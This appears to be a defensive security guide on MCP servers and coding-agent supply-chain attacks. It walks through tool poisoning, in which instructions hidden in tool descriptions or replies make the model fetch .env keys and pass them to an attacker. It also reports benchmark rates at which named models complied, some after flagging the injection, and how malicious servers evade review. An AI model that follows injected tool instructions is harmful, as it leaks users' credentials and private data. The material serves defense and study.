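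In ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, Idan Dardikman of Koi, which sells a product that screens packages, claimed that MCP servers like this one "bypass every security control from DLP [data loss prevention] to email gateways." This is true of a gateway that checks only the company's own outgoing mail, because Postmark delivers the copies directly. But "every" is too strong, because the log of sent messages could reveal the theft. Koi itself tells users to search their logs for blind copies to the developer's domain, giftshop.club. A weekly check for recipients that appear on every message would also have found the theft, without anyone knowing the domain in advance.

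The same approach would work with other kinds of tool. A calendar tool could invite an extra guest to each meeting, and a backup tool could save a second copy to another account. Tools that fetch web pages are a risk even when the server isn't malicious, because the model can put a secret in the web address it asks the tool to fetch. Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* reports that the testing company Equixly found unrestricted fetching in 30% of the MCP servers it analyzed.

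### Redirected model traffic

If an attacker changes the address where a coding agent sends its model requests, the attacker receives the user's instructions, parts of files and tool output without having to search the disk.

Apex Accelerator, a fake investment program for cryptocurrency companies, used this method. Jia Yu Chan and Daniel Stepanic published the original investigation in October 2026 in *Threat Command*, Elastic Security Labs' series of threat reports. According to The Hacker News' *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (2026), the group offered founders investment, free Claude and Gemini credits, coding tools and security audits. It contacted developers on X and told them to run its software as part of the investment process. It also appeared at in-person events, including a large cryptocurrency conference in Singapore, to seem genuine.

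One of its npm packages, @apexacc/cli, was a working coding agent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Gefälschter Accelerator kapert Agenten über npm*, explains that it was a copy of a legitimate open-source agent called Oh My Pi, with 1,351 of its 1,363 files unchanged. The changes took effect when the user started the agent:

- The package overwrote two environment variables that hold the key and the address for OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers. The agent still appeared to be using OpenRouter, but its requests went to the attackers' server.
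- It added the attackers' remote MCP server to the agent's configuration permanently. Through that server, the attackers could put their own instructions and tool descriptions into every prompt, even after a restart.
- It turned off approval prompts for tool calls.

In Elastic's test, the agent read a local file once, and the file's contents went to the attackers' server. This looks normal to the user because any coding agent sends the files it reads to a model.

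The second package, @apexacc/audit, was an MCP server that offered 18 security tools. It tried to register itself in Claude Desktop, Cursor and Windsurf, though a bug sometimes prevented this. Elastic found that all 18 tools returned made-up results. Made-up results can hide a theft if they are plausible and the user can't easily check them.

The attackers also used the agent to install other malware. On macOS, a fake dialog asked for the administrator's password, and a backdoor then took commands from the attackers. On Windows, a stealer collected browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, screenshots and the configuration files of AI tools. This extra malware made the campaign easier to detect, because antivirus software is more likely to recognize a stealer than a changed web address. An attacker who wanted only the model traffic could leave the extra malware out.

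Cornelißen recommends checking that variables such as OPENROUTER_BASE_URL and ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL contain the right addresses. This catches a lasting change to the user's settings, but the Apex package changed the values each time it started, so a user who printed the variables in a terminal could see the correct address while the running agent used another. On Linux, the agent's environ file may not reveal the change either, because it holds only starting values.

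A traffic log is a better way to detect redirected model requests. These requests are large, so the log would show a lot of data going to an unfamiliar address and little or nothing going to the usual provider. The provider's usage page offers a second check without special software. If someone has used an agent all day and their account shows no requests, the requests went somewhere else.

People also send their model traffic to strangers voluntarily. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* summarizes an August 2026 report from the SANS Internet Storm Center, a group that monitors attacks. The center had put a decoy model service on the internet. Somebody found it and included it in an offer of "free" models, and a real coding agent connected to it. The decoy received the session's history, the contents of the agent's file operations, its working folders and a list of its tools. It did not try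 to run anything. Security Arsenal, discussing the same experiment, points out that a hostile operator could have replied with tool calls, and an agent with approvals turned off would have carried them out.

Secrets can be stolen even when they are sent to the correct address. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that fake secrets placed in prompts revealed months of theft at three AI providers, which OpenRouter then dropped. The theft happened on the providers' side, so logs on the users' own networks would have shown only normal traffic to a service they had chosen.

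### Which alerts catch which routes

Nobody has tested all five safeguards side by side against these thefts, so the entries below are inferred from how each safeguard works. They assume a local server without a sandbox.

| Route | Antivirus | Tool approval prompts | Content filters | Address allowlists | Traffic logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct web request | Catches known malware; often misses new code | Miss it, because the server's code sends the request without asking | Catch readable secrets if the company decrypts web traffic; miss encrypted data | Block it unless the address is listed | Show the unfamiliar address, but a small upload is easy to overlook |
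| Permitted public service | Catches known malware; often misses new code | Miss it, for the same reason | Catch readable secrets if the company decrypts web traffic; miss encrypted data | Miss it, because the service is listed | Show a normal connection; the service's own log may show the new repository or upload |
| Name lookups (DNS) | Catches known malware and some unusual lookup patterns | Miss it, because lookups need no approval | Usually miss it, because many do not inspect DNS | Miss it unless the rules also cover lookups | Web logs miss it; DNS logs show long, odd names |
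| The tool's own function | Usually misses it, because sending email is the tool's job | Show the call, but not a recipient that the code adds later | Miss the added recipient if an outside mail service delivers the copy | Miss it, because the tool needs that service | Network logs show only the mail service; its message log shows the extra recipient |
| Redirected model traffic | May catch other malware in the package; usually misses the changed address | Miss it, because model requests need no approval | May catch keys in prompts if the company decrypts web traffic | Block an unlisted address; miss theft at a permitted provider | Show large uploads to an unfamiliar address; miss theft at the usual provider |

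## Leaks that pass through the model

In most of the thefts described so far, the attacker's own code read the secrets. A remote server or a well-sandboxed local one can read few or none of them itself, but it can still get a secret if the model fetches it with another tool and passes it on. Attackers cause this by hiding instructions in a tool's description or output, a technique called tool poisoning.

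### From a tool description to a stolen key

Suppose a user has registered a files server that can read the project folder and a remote weather server that belongs to an attacker.

1. The host application asks both servers for their tools. The weather tool's description explains how to get a forecast. It also contains an instruction to read the project's .env file first and put the contents in an argument named "context".
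2. The host application gives the model both servers' descriptions, so the attacker's instruction is in front of the model before the user types anything.
3. The user asks whether it will rain tomorrow.
4. The model treats the instruction as part of the directions for the weather tool and asks the files server for .env.
5. The files server returns the file, which contains a payment service's key. The key is now in the conversation.
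6. The model calls the weather tool with the name of the city and, as "context", the contents of .env.
7. The weather server keeps the key and returns an accurate forecast.

Each call looks legitimate on its own. Coding agents often read .env files, and the files server stayed inside the folder it is allowed to read. The weather tool received the arguments its description lists. Someone would have to compare the result in step 5 with the argument in step 6 to detect the theft.

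Sandboxing the weather server would not have helped, because that server opened no files and only received a message. Sandboxing the files server limits which files the model can fetch, but it permits the same reads whether the user or the attacker prompted them.

The attacker doesn't need a server. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which the attack text was in a file in a public GitHub repository. A developer's assistant read the file with a GitHub tool, followed the instructions in it, and used a second tool to send out data from private repositories. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) lists such attacks as "parasitic tool chains", in which every tool is legitimate and the harm comes from combining them.

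*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) identifies three parts of a server's messages that can carry an attacker's text. The tool description affects the model's planning, the argument descriptions affect the values the model fills in, and the tool's result affects what the model does next. The tool itself can be trivial, like the one in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) that adds two numbers. Its description contained an instruction to first read Cursor's MCP configuration file, which may hold the keys for every registered server.

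### Three demonstrations from 2025

In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) used a weather server to steal a bank balance. They added fewer than 25 lines of code to the example server from MCP's official documentation. One addition was a tool that sends data to webhook.site. The other was a prompt template, a ready-made request that a server offers for the user to select. The template presented the user's bank balance as useful for weather advice, such as whether to take public transport or a taxi.

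Claude Desktop was also connected to a server for Monzo, a British bank, that had access to one author's real account. When that author selected the template, the model looked up the balance and sent it to webhook.site along with the user's location and the time. The setup took less than two hours.

Claude Desktop asked for approval before each call, including the one that sent the balance away. The demonstration assumes that an ordinary user would approve them all. It was a single attack, carried out by people who knew it was an attack, and the paper names no model and gives no success rate. The weather server was a local program without a sandbox, so it might have been able to read the bank token directly from a file. The route through the model matters more for servers that can't read such files.

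In *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) tested a remote server that could reach the user's files only through an AI agent. The server offered one tool for looking up software documentation and another for sending feedback. When the agent sent feedback, the reply contained a receipt number and a request for the full contents of .env files, database connection settings and any security switches. The user's IT department supposedly required this information. The agent was meant to collect it with its other tools and return it through the feedback tool.

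Errico and colleagues report that "multiple commercial AI agents complied", but do not say which ones, how many they tested or how often each complied. The feedback tool's description included a request for logs and output from all of the user's MCP servers, which was a warning sign. The request for .env files appeared only in the reply, so someone who read the description before registering the server would not have seen it.

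A third demonstration, Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history*, targeted the conversation itself with a tool presented as a spelling and compliance checker. The tool's description contained an instruction for the model to send it the entire conversation, including other tools' output, once the words "thank you" appeared. Until then the tool did nothing unusual. An attacker could instead choose a trigger that picks out valuable conversations, such as a string in the format of an AWS key.

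A conversation can leak even when the host application keeps servers from reading it, as MCP's design principles require, because the model can copy it into a tool argument. Trail of Bits published the text of an attack that does this but did not name any models or report success rates.

### How often current models comply

Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, measured these leaks on 22–24 July 2026. They combined 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 ways of connecting a model to its tools (11 agent frameworks and OpenAI's API on its own), for 9,720 runs. In each run, the agent had a legitimate server that could read files and make web requests, a malicious server with poisoned tools, and a folder containing a fake secret. The user's request was harmless. A separate web server stood in for the attacker's machine and logged whatever reached it.

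The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 runs that produced a result, or 22.9%, but "success" here includes more than theft. The fake secret reached the attacker's machine in 255 runs, or 2.8% of the 9,215. In another 487, the agent contacted that machine without sending the secret. In most of the other 1,371, the agent called the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the call and sent nothing further. A real attacker would have received whatever those calls contained, so the true rate of theft is probably between 2.8% and 22.9%.

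The choice of model made the biggest difference:

| Model | Successful attacks | Runs with a result | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66 | 530 | 12.5% |
| GLM-5 | 129 | 530 | 24.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 | 529 | 44.0% |
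| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 refused explicitly 223 times and cited the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 was less consistent, and in four of its ten failures it identified the attack as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call. A secret may therefore have leaked even if the model warned about the attack in the chat.

The low rates in the table don't measure a given user's chance of losing a key. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated the whole experiment, 93.5% of the runs ended the same way as before, which suggests the result depends mostly on the wording and setup rather than luck. An attacker can try many wordings in private and publish one that works against a popular model. The scenarios also came from published techniques, which may have been in some of the models' training data.

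The wording mattered a great deal. Descriptions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance step worked 66% of the time. Instructions written in invisible characters failed in all 209 runs.

Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, got much higher rates with a different test. One of their 25 attacks used poisoned descriptions to make a model call a tool that the task didn't need. It succeeded 40% of the time against Claude Opus 4.7, 60% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 80% against GPT-5.5, with 15 trials per model. These rates measure unnecessary calls, not thefts, and a model may make such a call more readily than it would send out a password file. But the leak in the weather example begins with an unnecessary call (step 4), and these models often made one.

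Birhan and colleagues also tested attacks placed in a tool's reply, as in the feedback demonstration. The attacks succeeded 20% of the time against both Claude models, 47% against GPT-5.5 and 100% against Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3. The replies carried various harmful instructions, not only requests for secrets.

These figures supersede MCPTox, the best-known benchmark from 2025. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that MCPTox ran 1,348 malicious cases against 20 agent setups and found that more capable models were often easier to exploit. That pattern does not hold consistently in Shaikh and Montaruli's newer results. Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer large model did worse than its predecessor (43.7% against 21.6%). The pattern also appeared in Birhan and colleagues' test, where the two smallest models never made the unnecessary call,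 perhaps because they are poor at chaining tools.

The frameworks that connect the model to its tools added almost no protection. Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' code and found that none of them checks tool descriptions. In nine of the 12 setups, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time. The rate was lower for Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, because it rejects two tools with the same name, which blocked the scenarios that copied a legitimate tool's name. AG2's rate was only 4.6%, mainly because it rarely completed the outgoing call, and Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating it as a secure choice.

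The researchers sent five reports to four organizations, which rejected all of them. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft said of its AutoGen framework that the documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. The maintainers of MCP's software kit cited the host application's review of tool calls. In practice, this leaves whoever registers a server to check it.

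### The SANDWORM_MODE worm

Attackers have tried this route outside the laboratory. In February 2026, the security company Socket reported SANDWORM_MODE, a worm that spread through 19 malicious npm packages. According to CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026), the worm waited 48 to 96 hours on a developer's machine before unpacking its main program. It then wrote an MCP server into a hidden folder and, without the user registering the server, added it to the configuration files of Claude Desktop, Cursor, VS Code and Windsurf.

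According to CyberInsider's *New sandworm mode worm unleashed on the npm ecosystem*, the planted server offered tools with harmless-sounding names such as index_project and scan_dependencies. Hidden instructions directed the assistant to collect SSH keys, AWS credentials and npm tokens without telling the user. Endor Labs' *Sandworm mode dissecting a multi stage npm supply chain attack* also describes the server and its prompt injection.

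None of these reports gives a figure for how often assistants obeyed, so it is unclear whether the worm ever got a secret this way. The worm's own code also stole npm tokens, environment variables and the contents of password managers, so it didn't depend on the assistants.

An attacker whose code already runs on the machine might still use the coding assistant to disguise the activity. CrowdStrike investigated 14 of the worm's behaviors as possible alert triggers. Nine produced some signal, but only two were distinctive enough to show to customers, because ordinary developer tools do much the same things.

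The planted server sits outside the npm package, so uninstalling the package does not remove it. Anyone who installed one of the packages should look for unfamiliar entries in every host application's configuration, especially entries that point to hidden folders. Folder names seen so far include .dev-utils and .node-analyzer, but the worm generates them at random. The worm overwrites and deletes the user's files if it can neither spread nor send data out. Cutting an infected machine's network connection could trigger this, so shutting the machine down is safer.

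### Reading the full descriptions

Errico and colleagues note that many host applications don't show tool descriptions by default. A developer can see them by sending the server MCP's request for its tool list and reading the whole answer, including the description of each argument. Prompt templates need a separate request. Several things deserve suspicion:

- the name of another server's tool
- a file path or web address that the tool has no need for
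- an argument for "context", "logs" or "history" in a tool that does something simple
- an order to do something before answering the user
- a claim that company policy or the law requires a step
- text in a language that the rest of the server doesn't use

Reading the tool descriptions is quick for a server with three tools. GitHub's official server offers more than 90, and Errico and colleagues report that the descriptions total over 46,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book. Few people will read that much, and fewer will reread it after each update.

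Software can do some of the work of checking tool descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusually long descriptions. It caught 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine contained ordinary advice to use a related tool instead. Many of the scenarios it missed were worded as policy statements, written in another language or delivered outside the description.

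Using a model as the scanner did not solve the problem either. Birhan and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the user's request, every tool description and every reply. This cut the average success rate across eight kinds of attack from 80.6% to 41.2%. But the success rate of the poisoned descriptions that cause unnecessary calls didn't change for three of the four models tested. For GPT-5.5 it fell from 80% to 60%, a difference of one run out of five.

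Even a perfect reading of a tool's description covers only the text that the server sent that day. The server's owner can change the description later, and the feedback server put its request in a reply rather than in the description.

### Separating private data from the ways out

A leak through the model needs private data, text from an attacker and a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three from a conversation stops the leak. The table applies this to the four tools on the example workstation and the attacker's weather tool.

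| Tool | Reads private data | Brings in strangers' text | Can send data out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Files | Yes | Sometimes, in downloaded projects | No |
| Code hosting | Yes, in private repositories | Yes, in bug reports | Yes, in public comments |
| Database | Yes | Sometimes, in customers' messages | No |
| Email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weather | No | Yes, in its description and replies | Yes, in its arguments |

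The operator of a remote server receives every argument passed to its tools, so even a weather tool can send data out. Any remote tool from an unknown operator belongs in the last column. The "No" entries for the files and database tools assume that those servers are honest and connect only to what they need.

The user can then set up two profiles in the host application, or use two separate applications. One has the file and database tools but no tool that reaches strangers, and the other has web search and weather but no private data. This separation works only if the two share no conversation or saved memory, because a secret could pass through either.

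Using separate profiles is less convenient. A developer may want the agent to read a public bug report, find the fault in private code and post a reply, which requires all three ingredients at once. With separate profiles, the developer has to copy text between them by hand, and any instructions hidden in the bug report get copied into the private profile too. They can't cause a leak there because that profile has no way to send data out, but they could still make the agent damage files.

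Separation doesn't work for a tool that combines all three ingredients, as the email and code-hosting tools do. The user has to restrict what such a tool can do, for example by giving it a token that can read but not post. Many coding agents have a similar problem because they can run terminal commands, which can both read files and make web requests. Splitting up the MCP servers achieves little while the agent has an unrestricted terminal.

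### Tracking where data flows

When the tools must stay together, software can monitor the data that moves between them. Errico and colleagues propose a gateway, a program that relays all messages between the host application and its servers. It records each call's arguments and result, along with the user, time and server. If text from one server's result appears in an argument for another, the gateway can block the call. In the weather example, it would find the payment key in the result of step 5 and block step 6.

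Ordinary network filters are a poor substitute. Shen and colleagues point out that these filters often don't inspect MCP messages. A call to a local server travels over stdio instead of the network, so a network filter can inspect only what the server sends afterward.

Searching outgoing calls for exact copies of private text is easy to defeat, because a model can encode a key, split it over two calls or describe a document in its own words. Under a stricter rule, once the agent has read anything private, the gateway refuses every call that could send data out, whatever the call contains, until the user starts a new conversation. Encoding the data doesn't get around this rule, but the rule also blocks a lot of legitimate work, such as emailing a summary of a private file to a colleague.

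A gateway also delays each call, and someone has to maintain its rules. If it breaks down, the agent loses its tools unless the owner has set the gateway to let calls through unchecked. Errico and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks but do not measure the delay. They recommend keeping only masked copies of any credentials the gateway finds, because its records can themselves become a store of stolen secrets.

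The gateway can inspect only the messages that pass through it. If a coding agent reads .env with a built-in function instead of an MCP tool, the gateway has no record of where the key came from. It also can't inspect requests that a server's own code makes, like those that sent the extra copies in the Postmark theft.

### Requiring approval for risky combinations

In the bank demonstration, Claude Desktop showed a separate prompt for each call. A request to check a balance and a request to send "research data" each look reasonable to someone who has just asked for advice about taxis. An agent that makes 200 calls a day would also produce 200 prompts, and most users would soon tire of them and either approve them without reading or turn them off.

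A better rule is to let routine calls through and ask the user only when a conversation that contains private data is about to send something out. The approval prompt should show the destination, the complete argument and the tool the data came from. In the weather example, the user would see that a forecast request includes the contents of .env, which is much easier to refuse than a bare request to use the weather tool. The host application or gateway has to track data flows to produce this prompt, so the prompt has the same blind spots as the tracking. The server should not supply the prompt's text, because an attacker would write something reassuring.

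Users asked to approve a tool call can still make mistakes, particularly when the argument is long or encoded. For credential files, it is safer for the host application or gateway to refuse the call without asking. This rarely disrupts ordinary work, because an agent hardly ever has a good reason to put the contents of .env or an SSH key into another tool's argument.

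## Checking a tool before registering it

A gateway can block some leaks from a malicious tool, but never running the tool is safer. To register a local server, users often copy a few lines from the server's own instructions into the configuration file. MCP has no code inspection step, so registration depends on the user's trust in the tool. That trust usually comes from a registry listing, a GitHub page that looks popular or an AI assistant's suggestion, and attackers have exploited all three.

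### What a registry listing proves

MCP has an official registry of public servers, backed by Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and the server directory PulseMCP. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* labels it a preview and warns that its data may be reset before general release. Each entry gives a server's name, where to get it (such as an npm package or a web address) and how to start it, but the registry doesn't hold the server's code.

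The registry verifies who controls the name. Every name includes a GitHub account or an internet domain, so only the owner of the GitHub account "alice" can publish a server called io.github.alice/notes. A stranger can still open an account called "a1ice" and publish a server there, which will pass the check because the stranger does control that account.

The registry leaves code scanning to package libraries such as npm and PyPI, and to the marketplaces that copy its entries. Its maintainers expect marketplaces to fetch new entries about once an hour and perhaps add their own ratings or checks. If a server appears in five marketplaces, all five may therefore have copied the same unchecked entry.

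Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation." The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but they keep servers with security flaws. When they remove a server, they normally mark its entry "deleted" but leave it readable through the registry's API. Each marketplace then decides whether to drop its own copy, but neither step uninstalls the server from anyone's machine.

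A listing proves that whoever controls the name submitted the entry, but not that anyone has read the code or that the name belongs to the company a user has in mind.

### Two campaigns that faked the usual signs of trust

Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes FakeGit, an operation with about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them were disguised as MCP servers or as skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that add an ability to an agent. Many were advertised as connecting to workplace products such as Gmail, Databricks and Jenkins. The README, the page a visitor to a repository sees first, had instructions to download a ZIP file and run its contents. This installed a program called SmartLoader, which then installed malware that stole passwords and active browser sessions.

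Island, which sells a browser for companies, also tested whether AI assistants would recommend the fakes. Its researchers asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free Walmart MCP server. Gemini's first recommendation was a malicious repository, and ChatGPT called the same one the best place to start. When they asked Claude Code for a skill that writes film prompts, it recommended a harmless one but offered a malicious one as an alternative. Claude Code also repeated the attacker's instructions, including the advice to click "Run anyway" if Windows showed a warning. In other runs, it noticed the suspicious files and refused to recommend the repository. Island gives no success rates, so the tests don't show how often assistants make this mistake.

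An assistant can also suggest a server that was once reputable but has since been abandoned. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents install such servers, which they know from their training data, and that some have serious flaws nobody is fixing.

The second campaign, MIOU, included the two fake cryptocurrency servers that installed malware before any tool call, so an approval prompt would have come too late to help. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) summarizes the security company Apiiro's measurements of the operation's tricks. The table compares the usual signs of trust with what happened in both campaigns.

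| Sign of trust | What the attackers achieved |
| --- | --- |
| Stars on GitHub | Of 1,319 accounts that starred, copied or posted on MIOU repositories, 1,222 looked like fakes created in batches |
| Recent activity | A bot wrote 26,407 of MIOU's 26,511 commits (saved changes to the code) |
| Search ranking | A MIOU repository came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might run |
| Registry listings | FakeGit's skills and servers had more than 600 listings, on sites including LobeHub, Glama, MCP.so and MCP Market |
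| Downloads | Files in about 200 FakeGit repositories showed more than 14 million downloads |
| A known developer | The FakeGit account Naveenkm007 imitated the profile of a real developer, Naveenkm07 |

Island could not tell whether the attackers had submitted FakeGit's listings or the registries had collected them automatically. Some listings reproduced the attackers' README, including its download link. The download figure is not a count of victims, and it covers the whole operation, not just its AI tools.

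None of these signs can prove that a tool is safe, because an attacker can easily produce each of them. Their absence can still be a useful warning. One FakeGit repository with only 63 stars copied the name of a collection of Claude skills that had more than 67,000. Anyone who compared the two would have noticed the difference, but 63 stars look respectable to someone who sees only the copy.

ThreatRoundup reports that GitHub had removed 17 of the MIOU operation's repositories by 26 November 2026, but the operation was still adding new ones two days later.

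### Tools that change after approval

A tool can pass a careful review and become malicious a week later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who built up an audience with harmless skills before adding malware to them.

On 2 July 2026, the attacker created a GitHub organization called getpaperclipai and uploaded a copy of Paperclip, a popular AI tool whose real organization is paperclipai. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, a public registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel, and one already showed 2,264 installs. The skill files were still identical to the originals, so a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with them.

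On 11 July the attacker added a setup document in seven places, with instructions for the agent to download and run a program. The program searched up to 127 locations on a Mac or Linux machine for SSH keys, cloud credentials, .env files and similar secrets, then sent what it found to the attacker. The skills were on the registry's trending list that day. By 2 August the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family of skills, but this is not a count of unique users, and Zenity does not know how many people lost secrets.

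The main skill files never contained the command. They sent the agent to the setup document only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, so a reviewer who read just the main file would have missed the attack even after 11 July.

The same attacker put two malicious Python packages on PyPI. Security researchers caught the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, while the malicious skills stayed up for three weeks. One likely reason is that security companies have scanned PyPI for years and know what malicious code looks like, but a plain-English instruction to run a setup command looks much like ordinary documentation.

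Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* points out that people who had already installed them still had to delete their copies by hand.

An MCP server can change even faster. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a remote server that offered two tools for formatting and summarizing text. The server counted each client's tool calls, and after the third it began returning different tool descriptions and prompt templates. These told the agent to look for SSH keys, AWS credentials and shell history, and to hide the search from the user. A reviewer who read the descriptions and tried each tool once would have seen only the harmless version.

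The attacker tried to get other people to register the server for their users. On 10 August 2026, one GitHub account submitted 23 pull requests (proposed changes to other people's projects) within 74 minutes. Most of them added the server to a project's MCP configuration. No project had merged any of the pull requests when Fogel checked.

### What the July 2026 specification does about changes

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification of 28 July 2026 forbids what the Deadbugz server did. Its tool rules say that a server's tool list may depend on the user's permissions, but must not differ between connections or change as a side effect of the client's other requests. This rule applies to servers, and an attacker's server can ignore it. The tool rules do not require the host application to keep the descriptions a user approved, compare new ones with them or ask for approval again.

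The new version does make changes easier to notice. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), every tool list must now state how long the client can treat it as fresh, which is five minutes in the specification's example. Clients therefore no longer need to hold a connection open to learn about changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But a client that fetches a fresh list can pass its descriptions straight to the model, so poisoned descriptions can also reach the model sooner.

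Fogel recommends that host applications save a hash of each tool's definition when the user approves it, and ask for approval again if the definition changes. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if even one character of the text does. Users whose host application lacks this feature can add it with a wrapper, a program that sits between the application and the server. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes a wrapper called mcp-context-protector, which pins the server's configuration on first use and requires no changes to the server or the host application.

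Fingerprinting would have caught the Deadbugz server after the third call. It does not catch new code behind an unchanged description or an attack in a tool's reply. If a server's developers often reword their descriptions, it can also produce many approval requests, which users may start accepting without reading.

### Step 1: Confirm the publisher from its own site

The procedure below starts with the quickest checks, and a tool that fails one needs no further testing. The first check is to find the MCP documentation on the website of the company whose service the tool connects to, and follow its link to the repository or package. Someone who starts from a search engine, a marketplace or an assistant's answer is relying on that source to identify the right publisher.

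Checking whether the company links to a server catches most impersonators, because a real company has no reason to link to a fake. This check would have exposed FakeGit's Databricks server and postmark-mcp, the altered copy of Postmark's server. The company's documentation may also show that the company has retired a server that an assistant still recommends.

The check does not catch hijacked releases like those in the agent-framework attack, because the publisher was genuine. It also helps little with tools by independent developers, who may have no website other than their GitHub page. For those, it helps to compare the account name letter by letter with the name in older articles or in other projects that use the tool, and to look for an earlier project with the same code. Straiker, an AI agent security company, found a malicious copy of a server for Oura health rings that listed fake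 contributors and left out the genuine author.

### Step 2: Compare the package with its source

A package on npm or PyPI may contain different code from its GitHub repository, so reading the repository reveals little about the package. A reviewer can download the package without installing it, unpack it and compare its files with the same version in the repository. The command "npm pack" followed by the package name downloads an npm package. For Python, downloading a ready-built package (a "wheel") is safer, because preparing a source package can run its code.

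The comparison would have exposed both the agent-framework stealer and one of the Python packages in the Paperclip campaign. That package's public source was a harmless decoy, while its PyPI release came from files the attacker had uploaded by hand.

Some differences have an innocent explanation. Developers often write in TypeScript and publish the JavaScript that a compiler produces from it, so the two never match line by line. The reviewer then has to build the package from source and compare the result with the published version, and the two may differ even if nobody has tampered with the package.

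A quicker alternative is to check the package's provenance, a signed record of the repository and build process that produced it. This catches a package uploaded from an attacker's laptop with a stolen password, but not one built after an attacker has got into the build process. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes an npm release that had valid provenance and stole cloud credentials.

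Comparing a tool with its source code is useless when the source itself is malicious, as in MIOU, where victims ran the code straight from the repository. It is impossible for a remote server, whose operator can run something entirely different from the published code, as OX Security notes in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026).

### Step 3: Read the start command and everything it runs

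The configuration entry shows which program will start, and many attacks are visible there. The package name is the part to check most closely. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026) records a malicious npm package called mcp-server-github. The official server is @modelcontextprotocol/server-github, where the part before the slash identifies the organization that owns the package. Anyone who left out the organization and guessed the rest could install the attacker's package, which ran code during installation and sent out details such as the computer's name.

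Other things to look for in the entry are:

- a path to a hidden folder, like the one that four of the Deadbugz pull requests added
- a command that downloads something and runs it immediately
- a web address that does not belong to the publisher
- a request for a key that the tool has no use for

The reviewer next reads what the command installs. In an npm package, package.json lists any scripts that run during installation. A Python package may include a .pth file like the one that started the agent-framework stealer. For a skill, the reviewer has to open every document it refers to, and any further documents those refer to.

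File types can also reveal an attack. The ZIP file for FakeGit's Databricks server contained only a launcher, a program for running Lua code, and a 300 KB Lua program disguised as a text file. Island recommends rejecting any skill or server that installs through a downloaded executable. Another sign, which ThreatRoundup lists for MIOU, is large unreadable files with names such as bundle.pkg in what should be a Python project.

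This step does not require much programming knowledge, but it catches only attacks that look visibly odd. It can miss a package like postmark-mcp, which had a sensible name and an ordinary start command, and where the line that copied emails was in ordinary code.

### Step 4: Scan the code and the descriptions

Package scanners quickly check npm and PyPI releases for known malware and suspicious behavior, as they did with the Paperclip packages. They do not cover code that users copy directly from GitHub, so they did not check MIOU.

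Other scanners look for poisoned tool descriptions. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, argue that fixed rules cannot do this well because detection depends on what the text means. Their open-source scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, can test a running server and also uses a language model to examine the server's code and descriptions. An attacker may have hidden instructions in these telling the model to report that the server is safe, so the scanner is designed to treat everything it examines as untrusted.

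The best available accuracy figures for detecting poisoned descriptions are still those of Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner, which caught 44% of attacks and flagged 7.2% of harmless descriptions. If someone scans 1,000 tools and 10 of them are malicious, the scanner would flag about 4 of the malicious tools and 71 of the harmless ones at those rates, so only about one warning in 17 would be correct. About 6 of the roughly 924 tools that pass would be malicious, so a clean scan lowers the chance that a tool is malicious from 1% to 0.6%.

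The results depend heavily on where the tools come from. According to Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, the security company Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analyzed in the first weeks of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. If the same scanner checked a collection that bad, more than half of its warnings would be right, but about 11% of the tools that passed would still be malicious. (Both calculations assume that real attacks resemble the 45 in the test.)

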